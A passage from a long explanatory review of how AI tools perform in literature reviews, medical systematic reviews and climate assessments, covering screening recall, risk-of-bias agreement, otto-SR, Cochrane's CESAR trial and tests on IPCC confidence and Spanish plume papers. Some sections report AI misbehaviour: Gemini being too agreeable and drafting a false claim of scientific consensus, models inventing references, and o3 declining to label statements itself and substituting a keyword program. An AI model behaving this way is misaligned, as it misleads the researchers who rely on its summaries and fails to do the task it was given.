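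The spin also carried over into summaries. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite each abstract in plain language, and three models then rated the treatment's benefit from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The rating models were highly susceptible to spin, so the effect on human readers could be smaller.

The neutral versions were sometimes too negative. In one trial, the ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract called the new treatment "at least as effective" as the old one, and the rewritten version called it "not more effective". Both claims go too far, because the interval includes both a worse result and a worthwhile benefit. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore come from rewritten abstracts that were too negative.

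Abstracts may be getting more confident as more scientists write with language models. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine learning abstracts after these models came into wide use. Models may have removed these hedges, but writers could also have changed their habits for other reasons. Tone also varies by field. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), an AI judge rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics. A model that judged certainty by tone could mistake a field's writing habits for the strength of its evidence.

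### Compression

Any summary leaves things out, and the conditions of a finding are easy to cut. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, express this as a formula for the value of a summary of length L:

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, C is the effort of reading, and U is how safely the reader can act on the text. U stays near 1 as long as the summary keeps the conditions under which its claims hold, and falls sharply when it omits them.

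In an invented example, a 100-word summary of Smith's trial has an R of 0.9 and a U of 1. If C is the word count, the summary's value is 0.009. Cutting it to 50 words might lower R to 0.8 but raise the value to 0.016. Cutting it to 20 words removes the age limit, "over 75", so U drops to 0.1. If R also drops to 0.5, the value is 0.0025. The safe length depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to open the paper may not need the age limit, but a doctor choosing a treatment does.

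This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the smoothing study offers little support for it. On the largest dataset, a typical Claude Opus 5.5 report was about a hundredth as long as the documents it cited, and a typical Gemini report about a fiftieth, yet Opus smoothed far less. Luna and QUEST reports were both about 1/42 as long as the documents they cited, but QUEST smoothed more. Among reports from the same system, longer ones were slightly more smoothed. These comparisons are rough because most of the systems had not read the full documents.

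Models can also change a text's meaning without shortening it. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), cited in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, found this even when they asked models only to correct the grammar. To test the effect of compression properly, researchers would need to have one model summarise the same papers at several lengths and check which conditions disappear.

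People also leave out the conditions on findings. Spitale and Germani cite a 2009 study that traced a single claim through a network of citations. Scientists had restated findings without their conditions and presented hypotheses as facts simply by citing them. Such distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

### Training that rewards confidence

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer clear answers to hedged ones, the model will learn to sound sure. Peters and Chin-Yee propose this as a reason for overgeneralised summaries, and cite studies in which such training made models overconfident or less likely to hedge. Those studies tested tasks other than summarising, so they make the explanation plausible for summaries but don't confirm it.

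The study's evidence that refining models for users makes them generalise more is thin. ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview when tested, and it generalised less than ChatGPT-4o, which had been refined more for users. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, a finished product, generalised less than either. The Claude models also learned from ratings, and they generalised less than most of the models tested.

Other research describes the behaviour without tracing it to training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured helpful, decisive answers over expressing uncertainty. It also cites an experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" on Cochrane questions fits this pattern.

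Models may also overrate broad statements. In *Generics in science communication*, a follow-up to the work on overgeneralisation, models rated broad scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople and experts did. A model that rates "drug A prevents strokes" as no less credible than the version with an age limit may be more likely to drop the limit. The researchers raise this as a possible cause but did not test whether the models that gave the highest ratings also wrote the broadest summaries.

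To test how training on people's ratings affects summaries, researchers would need to compare summaries of the same papers written by one model before and after that stage of training. Developers have both versions, but outside researchers can usually get them only for open models.

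## How well does AI perform in working medical systematic reviews?

Reviewers usually use a model for one task at a time, such as sorting search results, and do the rest themselves. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 systematic reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening, but they frequently abandoned the tools. The biggest obstacle was not knowing how well a given tool worked.

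### Searching for studies

Reviewers normally search databases with Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND and OR, as in "drug A" AND ("stroke" OR "cerebrovascular accident"). The database returns every record that matches, and another team can repeat the search. Most AI search tools instead take a question in ordinary language and return a ranked list, which may change when the same question is asked again.

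In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared four AI tools with a librarian's search on an education topic. Each run could return up to 20 records. When Kudelka asked in ordinary language, the tools often returned fewer records, gave faulty references and found little of what was on the librarian's list. Boolean queries produced more records that she could trace to a real paper, but the results still changed between runs, so a list can be unreliable even if every record in it is genuine. Some of the low overlap with the librarian's list may come from the 20-record limit, because a short list can't include everything in a longer one.

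In medicine, independent researchers have tested Elicit, a commercial assistant that finds papers and extracts data from them. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of such tools, Elicit's results have higher precision but lower recall than the searches behind completed reviews, and they vary when someone repeats the search.

An invented example shows why a reviewer might dislike trading recall for precision. A librarian's search returns 5,000 records, including all 40 relevant studies, and an AI tool returns 100 records, including 20 of those studies. The tool's precision is 20%, compared with 0.8% for the librarian's search, and its list takes far less time to read. But the tool misses half the relevant studies, and the reviewer can't tell from its list which ones are missing.

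These comparisons could understate the tool's recall and precision. If researchers count only the studies in the finished review as relevant, a relevant study that the tool finds but the reviewers missed counts as a false positive. That doesn't explain why repeated searches give different results.

The evidence on Elicit's competitors is thinner. According to the wiki, Undermind's search-performance figures come from its vendor's own benchmark. A small study rated Undermind and the paid version of Elicit highly, but its raters often disagreed with each other. Consensus had high precision on one tissue-engineering question, but broader comparisons don't support using that result as a general estimate. None of the tools has proved better overall than a conventional library search.

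### Screening and the cost of one missed trial

Screening looks like an easier job for a model, because the records are already there and the reviewers have written down which studies they want. But discarding a relevant record is a much worse mistake than keeping an irrelevant one, because probably nobody will look at the discarded study again, whereas someone can reject the irrelevant record later in a few minutes.

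Suppose five trials test whether a drug prevents strokes, and the screening tool keeps four of them.

1. Each of the four has a log risk ratio of −0.22 and a standard error of 0.20, so each has a weight of 1/0.20², or 25.
2. Pooling the four gives −0.22 with a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.10. The risk ratio is 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.98), a significant benefit.
3. The discarded trial was larger and had a log risk ratio of 0.10, slightly favouring the placebo. Its standard error is 0.15 and its weight 44.4.
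4. Pooling all five gives (100 × −0.22 + 44.4 × 0.10) / 144.4, or −0.12, with a standard error of 0.083. The risk ratio is now 0.89 (0.75 to 1.04), which is inconclusive.

If an AI tool finds four of the five trials of a drug but misses the one that contradicts the others, its recall is 80%, which would be respectable in many other uses of AI. In a systematic review, the reviewers would report that the drug works, and their readers would see only the four trials that agree.

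Even a tool with very high recall can miss eligible trials. If a review has ten eligible trials and the tool finds each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one.

Some recent systems do better. *Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models* (2025) tested one on a search that returned roughly 15,000 records, a figure inferred from the paper's percentages. The system narrowed these to 78, including all 20 studies that people had selected. Screening took 25.5 hours, including a manual check of the 78, and the researchers reported a 95.5% saving in manual screening time. Rayyan, an established screening program, also kept every relevant study at a cautious setting, but it excluded only about half the records, and the work took 81.3 hours.

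The system found 20 out of 20, but its true recall could still be as low as 83%. One search also can't show how the system would do on a topic with vaguer criteria.

The largest figures come from otto-SR, a system for automating reviews built by Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues ran it on 32,357 records from five reviews and compared it with graduate-level researchers.

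| Screener | Recall | False-positive rate | Chance of losing at least one of ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 2.1% | 29% |
| Human researchers | 81.7% | 1.9% | 87% |

The last column is calculated from the recall, again assuming independent misses. The human figure is surprisingly low, particularly as the original abstract described the comparison as a traditional workflow with two people. This may be partly because the reference standard was the original review teams' decisions. Those teams had probably discussed borderline cases among themselves, and newcomers working from the written criteria could reasonably decide some of them differently. But the same would be true of otto-SR, which still matched the teams far more often.

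Combining several screeners and keeping every record that at least one selects can also raise recall. If two screeners each miss 10% of relevant studies independently, together they miss only 1%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because two models may misjudge the same confusing abstract. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews.

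Their first tests used equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant records. This is a sensible way to choose a prompt, but precision would be much lower in a real search, where few records are relevant. This difference in the share of relevant records alone can make one report on a model promising and another disappointing.

*Large language models for systematic reviews*, a survey of evaluations up to December 2025, found that the evaluations usually reported good performance but rarely had safeguards that an outsider could verify. Such safeguards matter because a team that keeps adjusting a prompt until it catches every study in one review learns little about how the prompt will perform on another.

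### Judging the risk of bias

After reviewers choose the studies, they appraise them. For randomised trials, most Cochrane reviewers use RoB 2, which covers five domains: how the researchers randomised patients, whether patients got their assigned treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Reviewers answer set questions in each domain and rate it as low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain rating.

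Small disagreements therefore add up across domains. If a model matches the reviewers on each domain 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it matches them on all five for only 59% of trials (0.9⁵). That is close to the 57.5% to 70% agreement on overall ratings in the risk-of-bias study described earlier. Models may also be better at some domains than others. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on Cochrane data. GPT-4o screened abstracts well, but accuracy on risk of bias varied by domain.

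Cao and colleagues report much better results for otto-SR. On 345 studies from 12 reviews, its agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale (used for observational studies), and 0.74 for QUADAS-2 (used for studies of diagnostic tests).

Those numbers are values of Gwet's AC2, not percentages. Like Cohen's kappa, AC2 corrects for chance agreement, but it behaves very differently when nearly all the ratings are the same. If reviewers rate 2 of 100 trials at high risk of bias and the rest at low risk, a program that calls all 100 low risk agrees with them on 98. Kappa is 0, because the program has shown no ability to tell the trials apart, while AC2 is 0.98. AC2 can also give partial credit for near misses, such as "some concerns" instead of "high".

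Real reviews usually contain more than 2% high-risk trials, so otto-SR almost certainly did better than this program. But a score of 0.98 is weak evidence that otto-SR can identify the badly biased trials, which matter most when a weak study contradicts a strong one.

The reference standards also differed. Cao and colleagues had people adjudicate the original reviewers' ratings without knowing where they came from, whereas the earlier study compared a model directly with each group of reviewers. Adjudication is an improvement if it removes the reviewers' mistakes, but it unfairly favors the model if the adjudicators look only at disagreements, because an error shared by the model and the reviewers then counts as correct. Part of the gap between 0.98 and 57.5% therefore comes from the difference in scoring rather than from a better system.

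The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes that general-purpose models have not shown enough agreement with experts to appraise studies on their own. It adds that workflows relying on agreement between a person and a model may help with simple checklists, but that the benefit falls sharply when the judgement depends on context.

Models can appraise finished reviews in addition to trials, which is useful when two reviews disagree. Forero, Abreu and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen assess 20 reviews with two standard tools, ROBIS and AMSTAR 2 (*Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, 2025). Gemini agreed most closely with the experts, but 20 reviews are too few to rank the four chatbots with much confidence.

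### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews. This part of the work attracted the most attention when their preprint appeared in June 2025. On the library news site infoDOCKET, Price (2025) reproduced the original abstract, which described otto-SR as an "end-to-end" workflow from the initial search to the analysis. Price also posted an extract from *Nature*'s news report, in which the team said the 12 reviews took two days and updating one of them took 20 minutes.

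Justin Clark, a specialist in review automation at Bond University in Australia, told *Nature* that his excitement faded when he read the Otto-SR study closely because "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". Otto-SR screened records and extracted data, but did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark expected AI to be able to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but expected generating a review from scratch to take longer.

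Later versions of the work describe a narrower scope. When Cao presented it to ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research, the aim was to automate the two most labour-intensive tasks. The revised preprint adds a third task, assessing risk of bias, which answers one of Clark's objections but not the others.

The revised version also reports results after two people checked the output. Across the 12 reviews, which had 146,276 records to screen, Cao and colleagues count 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses after the checks, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

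Some of the 50 studies may be trials published after Cochrane's original searches, rather than studies its authors overlooked, because otto-SR was updating the reviews as well as reproducing them. If Cochrane's authors had missed eligible studies at the same rate as the human researchers in the screening test, they would have missed about 14. A change in significance also doesn't necessarily mean that the new result contradicts the old one.

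Otto-SR also missed some studies. It wrongly excluded a median of zero eligible studies per review, but the upper quartile was 0.25, which implies that about three of the 12 reviews lost at least one. In the example of the five stroke trials, one study was enough to change the conclusion.

The human checks were a substantial part of the process. If the screening test's 2.1% false-positive rate held for all 146,276 records, otto-SR would have kept about 3,000 ineligible ones. At five minutes each, one person would need 250 hours to reject them, and two people each checking all of them independently would need 500 hours in total. The real number may have been much lower, but a figure of two days means little without knowing how long people spent checking.

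The team has confirmed that its system can find eligible studies that change an analysis, with people verifying them. Outsiders have had little chance to test the system's other abilities. According to UBC Wiki, the developers had not released otto-SR to the public as of 2026, and the librarian who wrote the page could not get access to assess it.

### How much time does AI save?

The most detailed timing data come from outside medicine. *AI assisted vs human only evidence review*, a UK government comparison, timed the same rapid review with and without AI. The AI-assisted version took 90.5 hours and the human-only version took 117.75, so AI assistance took 23% less time overall. Analysing the chosen papers took 56% less time. Leak-Smith reports in *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review* that the AI-assisted review was less fluent and needed more revisions. A single pair of reviews can't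 separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people using them, but it makes sense that total time fell by less than analysis time, because speeding up one phase doesn't shorten the others.

Academics at the University of Oxford and Imperial College London say in a paper that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, but that people will still have to oversee the work to ensure it is accurate. Times Higher Education covered the paper in *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (December 2026).

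A 20-fold speedup is plausible for screening, where the 95.5% saving described above amounts to a factor of 22, but it is a much stronger claim about a whole review. Suppose a review takes 1,000 hours, including 300 for screening and 200 for data extraction. If AI does both 20 times faster, they take 25 hours together and the whole review takes 525, which is less than twice as fast. To finish the review 20 times faster, the team would have to do everything, including human oversight, in 50 hours.

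Different studies' estimates of the time saved are also hard to combine. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* collected such estimates in June 2025, but the studies measured savings so differently that it could only describe the results in words. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, time spent writing prompts and checking the output can cancel out some of the gain, and a search may be faster only because it finds fewer studies.

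### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane is running its own test of AI review tools, with support from the Wellcome Trust. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a design borrowed from the adaptive platform trials that tested several Covid-19 treatments at once. In such a trial, all the treatments share one control group, and researchers can drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again. This suits AI tools, which may be out of date by the time a conventional study ends.

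CESAR will test AI tools against a control, the usual human-only process. Gartlehner presented the plan in April 2026 in slides titled *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. The researchers will randomly allocate the tools to 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews that are due for an update. They will compare people alone, people with a tool, and the tool alone at screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data.

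Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 tools submitted by developers, with five others in reserve. Otto-SR and Elicit were both on the shortlist of nine, and each scored 7 out of 10 for following the principles of responsible AI use. Laser AI scored 6, so other criteria, such as technical feasibility and data protection, must have counted too. Gartlehner declares a conflict of interest because RTI International, one of his two institutions, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He has no personal relationship with either company.

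CESAR will measure several things that most evaluations leave out. The researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether recall changes. When they time each task, they will include the time someone spends verifying the output. They will also track how errors affect the meta-analysis and the certainty of the evidence. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner describes CESAR as the first study that aims to quantify how such errors affect a review's findings.

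There was no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform, so the team based many of its limits on a survey of what people in the field expect. Cochrane will drop a tool that crosses either of two limits.

| Measure | Drop the tool if its result is below | Drop the tool if its 95% confidence interval ends below |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Share of irrelevant studies rejected at full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
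| Recall in data extraction | 90% | 98% |

A tool must also be dropped if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain major errors, defined as errors that could lead to wrong conclusions.

The second limit removes a tool only if the whole confidence interval for its recall is below 95%, so a tool can stay in the study because there is too little evidence to reject it. A tool that finds 45 of 50 relevant studies has a recall of 90%, but it stays because its interval reaches about 97%. One that finds 180 of 200 has the same recall but is removed, because its interval ends at about 94%. Staying in the study therefore does not prove that a tool's recall is 95%.

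Cochrane planned interim analyses for the middle of 2026, but in mid-September it still expected the findings "later in the year" (Cochrane, 2026, *Methods Report 2026*). The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner works, lists 30 November as the end of the project. The results will cover screening and extraction but not searching or risk-of-bias assessment, where the evidence for AI is weaker.

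### The rules for reviewers

Review authors can already use AI without waiting for CESAR, under a joint position published in November 2025 by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (Flemyng, 2025). They remain responsible for the review and must justify using AI, which includes demonstrating that the tool is sound, suits the particular review and doesn't undermine the conclusions. They must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for instance about which studies are eligible, how biased they are or how certain the evidence is. Cochrane has since added a subheading for this declaration to all its reviews.

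Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), a set of guidance documents last updated in March 2026, gives more detailed advice. It sorts uses of AI into five categories.

| Category | What reviewers may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use it after someone has checked it, usually by reading all of it |
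| Requires validation within the review | Use it if the tool performs well enough in a test on the review itself |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point or an addition to the usual methods |
| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on it |

A person needs to check any protocol drafted with a chatbot. Search agents such as Elicit and Undermind are acceptable for a first look at the literature, but not for the formal search. This fits the independent evaluations, in which the studies Elicit listed were mostly relevant, but it missed others.

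Validating a tool within the review is difficult, at least for screening. A team might have two people screen 1,000 records by hand and check whether the tool finds the same relevant studies. If one record in 200 is relevant, the sample will contain about five relevant studies. Even if the tool finds all five, its true recall could be as low as 48%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 95%, the tool would have to find 72 relevant studies without missing any. The team would need to screen about 14,400 records to get that many, which may be every record the search returned.

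A tool is easier to test when a team is updating a review, because the team can run it on the old search results and see which of the previously included studies it misses. However, many reviews include far fewer than 72 studies, and a model may have seen the published review in training.

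## How well does AI review climate and weather research?

Researchers know very little about how well automation works for climate reviews, according to de Rijke, van den Hurk and colleagues (2025) in *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact Report on the MANILA24 Workshop*. They also report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses this research, drew on more than 34,000 papers and reports for a single 2022 volume with 270 authors. Reviewers of medical research can often start from randomised trials, but climate scientists can't run a controlled experiment on the whole planet, so they combine measurements, traces of past climates and computer simulations.

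### Evidence that overlaps

Two climate papers can agree because they rely on the same measurements. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (Haufs, Bücher and Schröter, 2026) compares two rainfall datasets whose values are nearly identical in the years that both cover. If two papers each used a different one of these datasets, a model that treated them as separate confirmations would count much the same evidence twice. An error shared by both datasets also wouldn't show up as a disagreement between the papers.

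Haufs and colleagues treat simulations from different climate models as roughly independent, whereas Adamu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Climate Knowledge*, warn that many models share code or components. Both can be right, because each model generates its own sequence of wet and dry years, so their random variations are independent, but models that share code can still be wrong in the same direction.

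Shared errors make an average much less certain than it looks. If n models each have a standard error of s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, the standard error of their average is:

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose ten models estimate future warming, each with a standard error of 0.5°C. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.16°C. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.37°C, and the average is less precise than an average of two independent models. Some models are also less realistic than others. Several in a recent set of more than 50 were "too hot", so a plain average would have overestimated warming. IPCC scientists said models should be weighted by how realistic they are.

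The method of combining results can also change the answer. Haufs and colleagues studied the rainfall from Storm Boris, which flooded parts of Central Europe in September 2024. They found no significant effect of climate change on the rainfall when they used the standard method of World Weather Attribution, a group that studies such events, but they did find one with a modified version of that method and with a new method of their own. If these results appeared in separate papers, a model might report a contradiction, although they come from different methods applied to the same data on the same storm.

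Climate findings depend on location as much as medical findings depend on which patients were studied. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) includes a finding that a weaker Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat northwards, could bring the southern Amazon more rain in the dry season. The scientists who collaborated on the study expected the northern Amazon to dry out. If a model shortened both locations to "the Amazon", the two claims would seem to conflict.

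### Confidence that depends on agreement

The IPCC attaches a confidence level to many of its statements, from very low to very high. According to *ClimateX* (2023), which introduced a collection of these statements, the level is based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Disagreement also lowers a GRADE rating in medicine, but climate scientists rarely have randomised trials, so they rely more on agreement between different kinds of evidence.

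Suppose seven of ten equally good studies find that an ocean current has weakened, and three find that it hasn't. If a search misses those three, the reviewers have 30% less evidence but could end up more confident, because agreement among the studies they see rises from 70% to 100%. A summary that cites all ten studies but plays down the disagreement would have the same effect.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested whether models could reproduce the IPCC's confidence levels. They removed the level from 300 statements and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people without climate expertise and 25% for random guessing. A much smaller model, trained on thousands of other IPCC statements, scored 53.7%.

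None of these models received the studies behind the statements, so they may have relied largely on the wording. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 statements itself and wrote a short program that searched for phrases such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program scored 40.7%, not far below the best models.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the IPCC prints the confidence level in brackets after each statement, so a search could have returned the answer itself, and the researchers did not rule this out.

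The models were also overconfident, especially about statements with low or medium confidence. Part of this is unavoidable, because any wrong answer about a "low" statement has to be too high. Across all statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were too high by an average of 0.07 of a confidence level, and Llama 3 70B's by 0.44.

The paper's main conclusion, that longer reasoning makes models worse at this task, is only partly convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a moderate amount and 41.7% with the maximum. The gain from a little reasoning disappeared with more, but the maximum setting was no less accurate than no reasoning.

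### Writing an assessment with Gemini

Judging confidence from the studies themselves is harder. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists and a Gemini-based assistant wrote an 8,000-word assessment of whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) could collapse. Measurements, traces of past climates and models conflict on this question. The assistant chose sources from a collection of about 1,660 papers and drafted each section. The scientists then revised the text, often by giving the assistant instructions. The group produced 104 versions, including versions of the outline.

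Gemini wrote in its draft that there was a scientific consensus that the AMOC is weakening and that human activity is a significant cause. The scientists changed this to say that the AMOC "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. They also added evidence that the draft had missed. Ocean measurements and estimates of heat passing between sea and air suggest that the AMOC has been more stable than previously thought. As in the example of the ten studies, the draft had left out contrary evidence and overstated agreement.

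Buck and colleagues also report that the scientists lowered a confidence level from medium to low, but the two ratings apply to different claims. The outline the scientists had approved gave medium confidence to a weakening since the mid-20th century. Gemini's draft gave medium confidence to a weakening since pre-industrial times. In the final text, the scientists gave low confidence to the claim that human activity alone explains a long-term decline. Separating the trend from its cause improved the text more than lowering the rating for the same claim would have.

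When scientists pressed Gemini to consider a study with conflicting results, it also sometimes gave that study far more space than the rest of the evidence justified. When it had to combine several estimates of how much a collapse would cool the climate, it sometimes used a single number from one source instead. Eight of the 13 scientists said they had seen Gemini being too agreeable. In a survey afterwards, four mostly trusted it to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, five trusted it somewhat but checked heavily, four did not trust it at all, and none trusted it completely.

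Buck and colleagues report that 93.9% of the sentences in the draft survived into the final report. That figure makes the draft look better than it was, because they counted a sentence as surviving if the final report covered the same theme. Even the false claim of consensus could count. Of the sentences in the final report, 58.3% had no counterpart in the draft.

The scientists logged about 46.5 hours on the assessment, and most of those who estimated how long it would have taken without AI said 100 to 200 hours. The time saved is uncertain because no comparison group did the work without AI, and the logged hours exclude any work done outside the tool. The scientists also co-authored the study, which Google DeepMind ran jointly with several research institutes.

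### Checking claims against climate papers

Models can write knowledgeably about the climate and still cite sources that don't exist. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, without web search, on *CLINB*, which is built from questions people had asked a climate chatbot. They judged that the best answers matched or exceeded those of people with a PhD, but the models invented 10–25% of their references.

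Huebscher and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft marking guides, which climate scientists then corrected. Some drafts were overconfident, and the researchers link this to published research, where positive findings are over-represented. If they are right, a model could overstate the evidence even when it summarises published papers accurately.

ClimateCheck, a competition for research teams, tests whether models can match claims to evidence. Each system receives a claim written in the style of a social media post, such as one about how temperatures have changed, and must find the five most relevant abstracts. It then labels each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information to judge it. The 2025 edition used a collection of 394,269 publications, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025).

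*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev et al., 2026) reports that the best new entry found 44% of the abstracts known to support or refute each claim. This is better than it sounds, because the test claims averaged about six such abstracts, so a list of five often couldn't include them all, and systems got no credit for relevant abstracts that nobody had labelled. The same entry had an F1 of 0.74 for predicting the labels, only slightly above the previous year's winner.

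Abstracts that refuted a claim were the hardest to label. Abu Ahmad and colleagues examined three systems most closely, one of which used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. That system labelled 39% of refuting abstracts, and 48% of those that didn't give enough information, as supporting the claim. At these rates, it would produce about 530 false "supports" labels across the whole test set, compared with 749 abstracts that do support a claim. A reviewer who relied on these labels would greatly overestimate how many abstracts support the claims.

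ClimateCheck compares one claim with one abstract at a time, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover conflicting findings across papers. None of these evaluations directly tests whether models can detect contradictions between climate papers, and such tests are scarce. The closest equivalent is a weather study that gave AI tools a set of papers whose disagreements experts had already documented.

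### Finding 102 papers on the Spanish plume

A Spanish plume is a stream of warm, dry air that can flow over moist air near the ground in western Europe. The dry air acts as a lid, and severe thunderstorms can develop when the moist air breaks through. Some scientists use the term for the dry air, some for the whole weather pattern and some for both. Others wrongly apply it to the moist air underneath.

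In 2025, the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues published a review of this confusing literature. They found 102 papers containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume", of which 18 discussed it substantively and 84 only mentioned it. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues used that review to test AI tools on four steps: finding the papers, reading them, combining them and proposing future research.

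For the search, the researchers gave five tools the same prompt in July and August 2026. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The other three search through their providers' own services. The researchers ran both coding agents again after logging in to a university library.

| Tool | Model | Papers found, of 102 | Found after library login |
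|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Together, the five tools found only 57 papers without the library login, and each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial ones. Gemini's output gave a count of 35 papers that passed its screening but named only 16 that were on the list, so its true total may be higher.

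With the login, the difference between the two coding agents fell from 27 papers to 3. Someone who compared them only without the login might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at searching than Claude Opus 5, but most of the gap came from access.

Lack of subscriptions was only one reason the agents missed papers. The American Meteorological Society makes its papers free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 papers. Codex wasn't blocked and found eight. The journal *Weather* published 35 of the 102 papers, and its publisher supplies many of the older ones as scanned images that a text search can't read. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Logging in gave the agents access to subscriptions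 and also got them past some of the blocks on automated visitors, so the test can't separate the two effects.

The login matters even more for finding contradictions, because a search has to find both papers. If the chances of Codex finding each paper were independent, it would have found both papers in about 17% of conflicts without the login and about 65% with it.

The missing papers also tended to be older. The five tools together found 78% of the papers from 2020 onwards but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Without the login, Codex found none of the four papers from before 1995. One of these is the 1968 paper that first described the plume, and a tool that hasn't found it can't tell that later papers differ from the original description.

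### Reading and combining the papers

The researchers next gave all 102 papers to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers only from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a table with one row per paper, recording among other things whether the paper discussed the plume in substance.

All three recognised the 18 substantial papers, but they also classed many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Codex did this with 66 of them (79%), NotebookLM with 65 (77%) and Claude Code with 34 (40%). Only 21% of the papers Codex called substantial were, compared with 18% if it had called every paper substantial. Someone who used Codex's table to count the evidence for a claim could give a paper that mentions the plume once the same weight as one devoted to it.

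The tools quoted papers much more reliably than they interpreted them. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was exact, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. When the tools recorded whether a paper used the term for the dry air, the weather pattern or both, they matched Schultz's review on only 64–75% of papers for each meaning. These errors could create false contradictions or hide real ones, because two papers can seem to disagree about the plume when they are describing different things.

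The tools then wrote a synthesis of the papers under ten themes. Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which synthesis. Reviewer A was Schultz, and reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on his review.

| Tool | Papers cited | Accuracy (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (A) | Insight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 41 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
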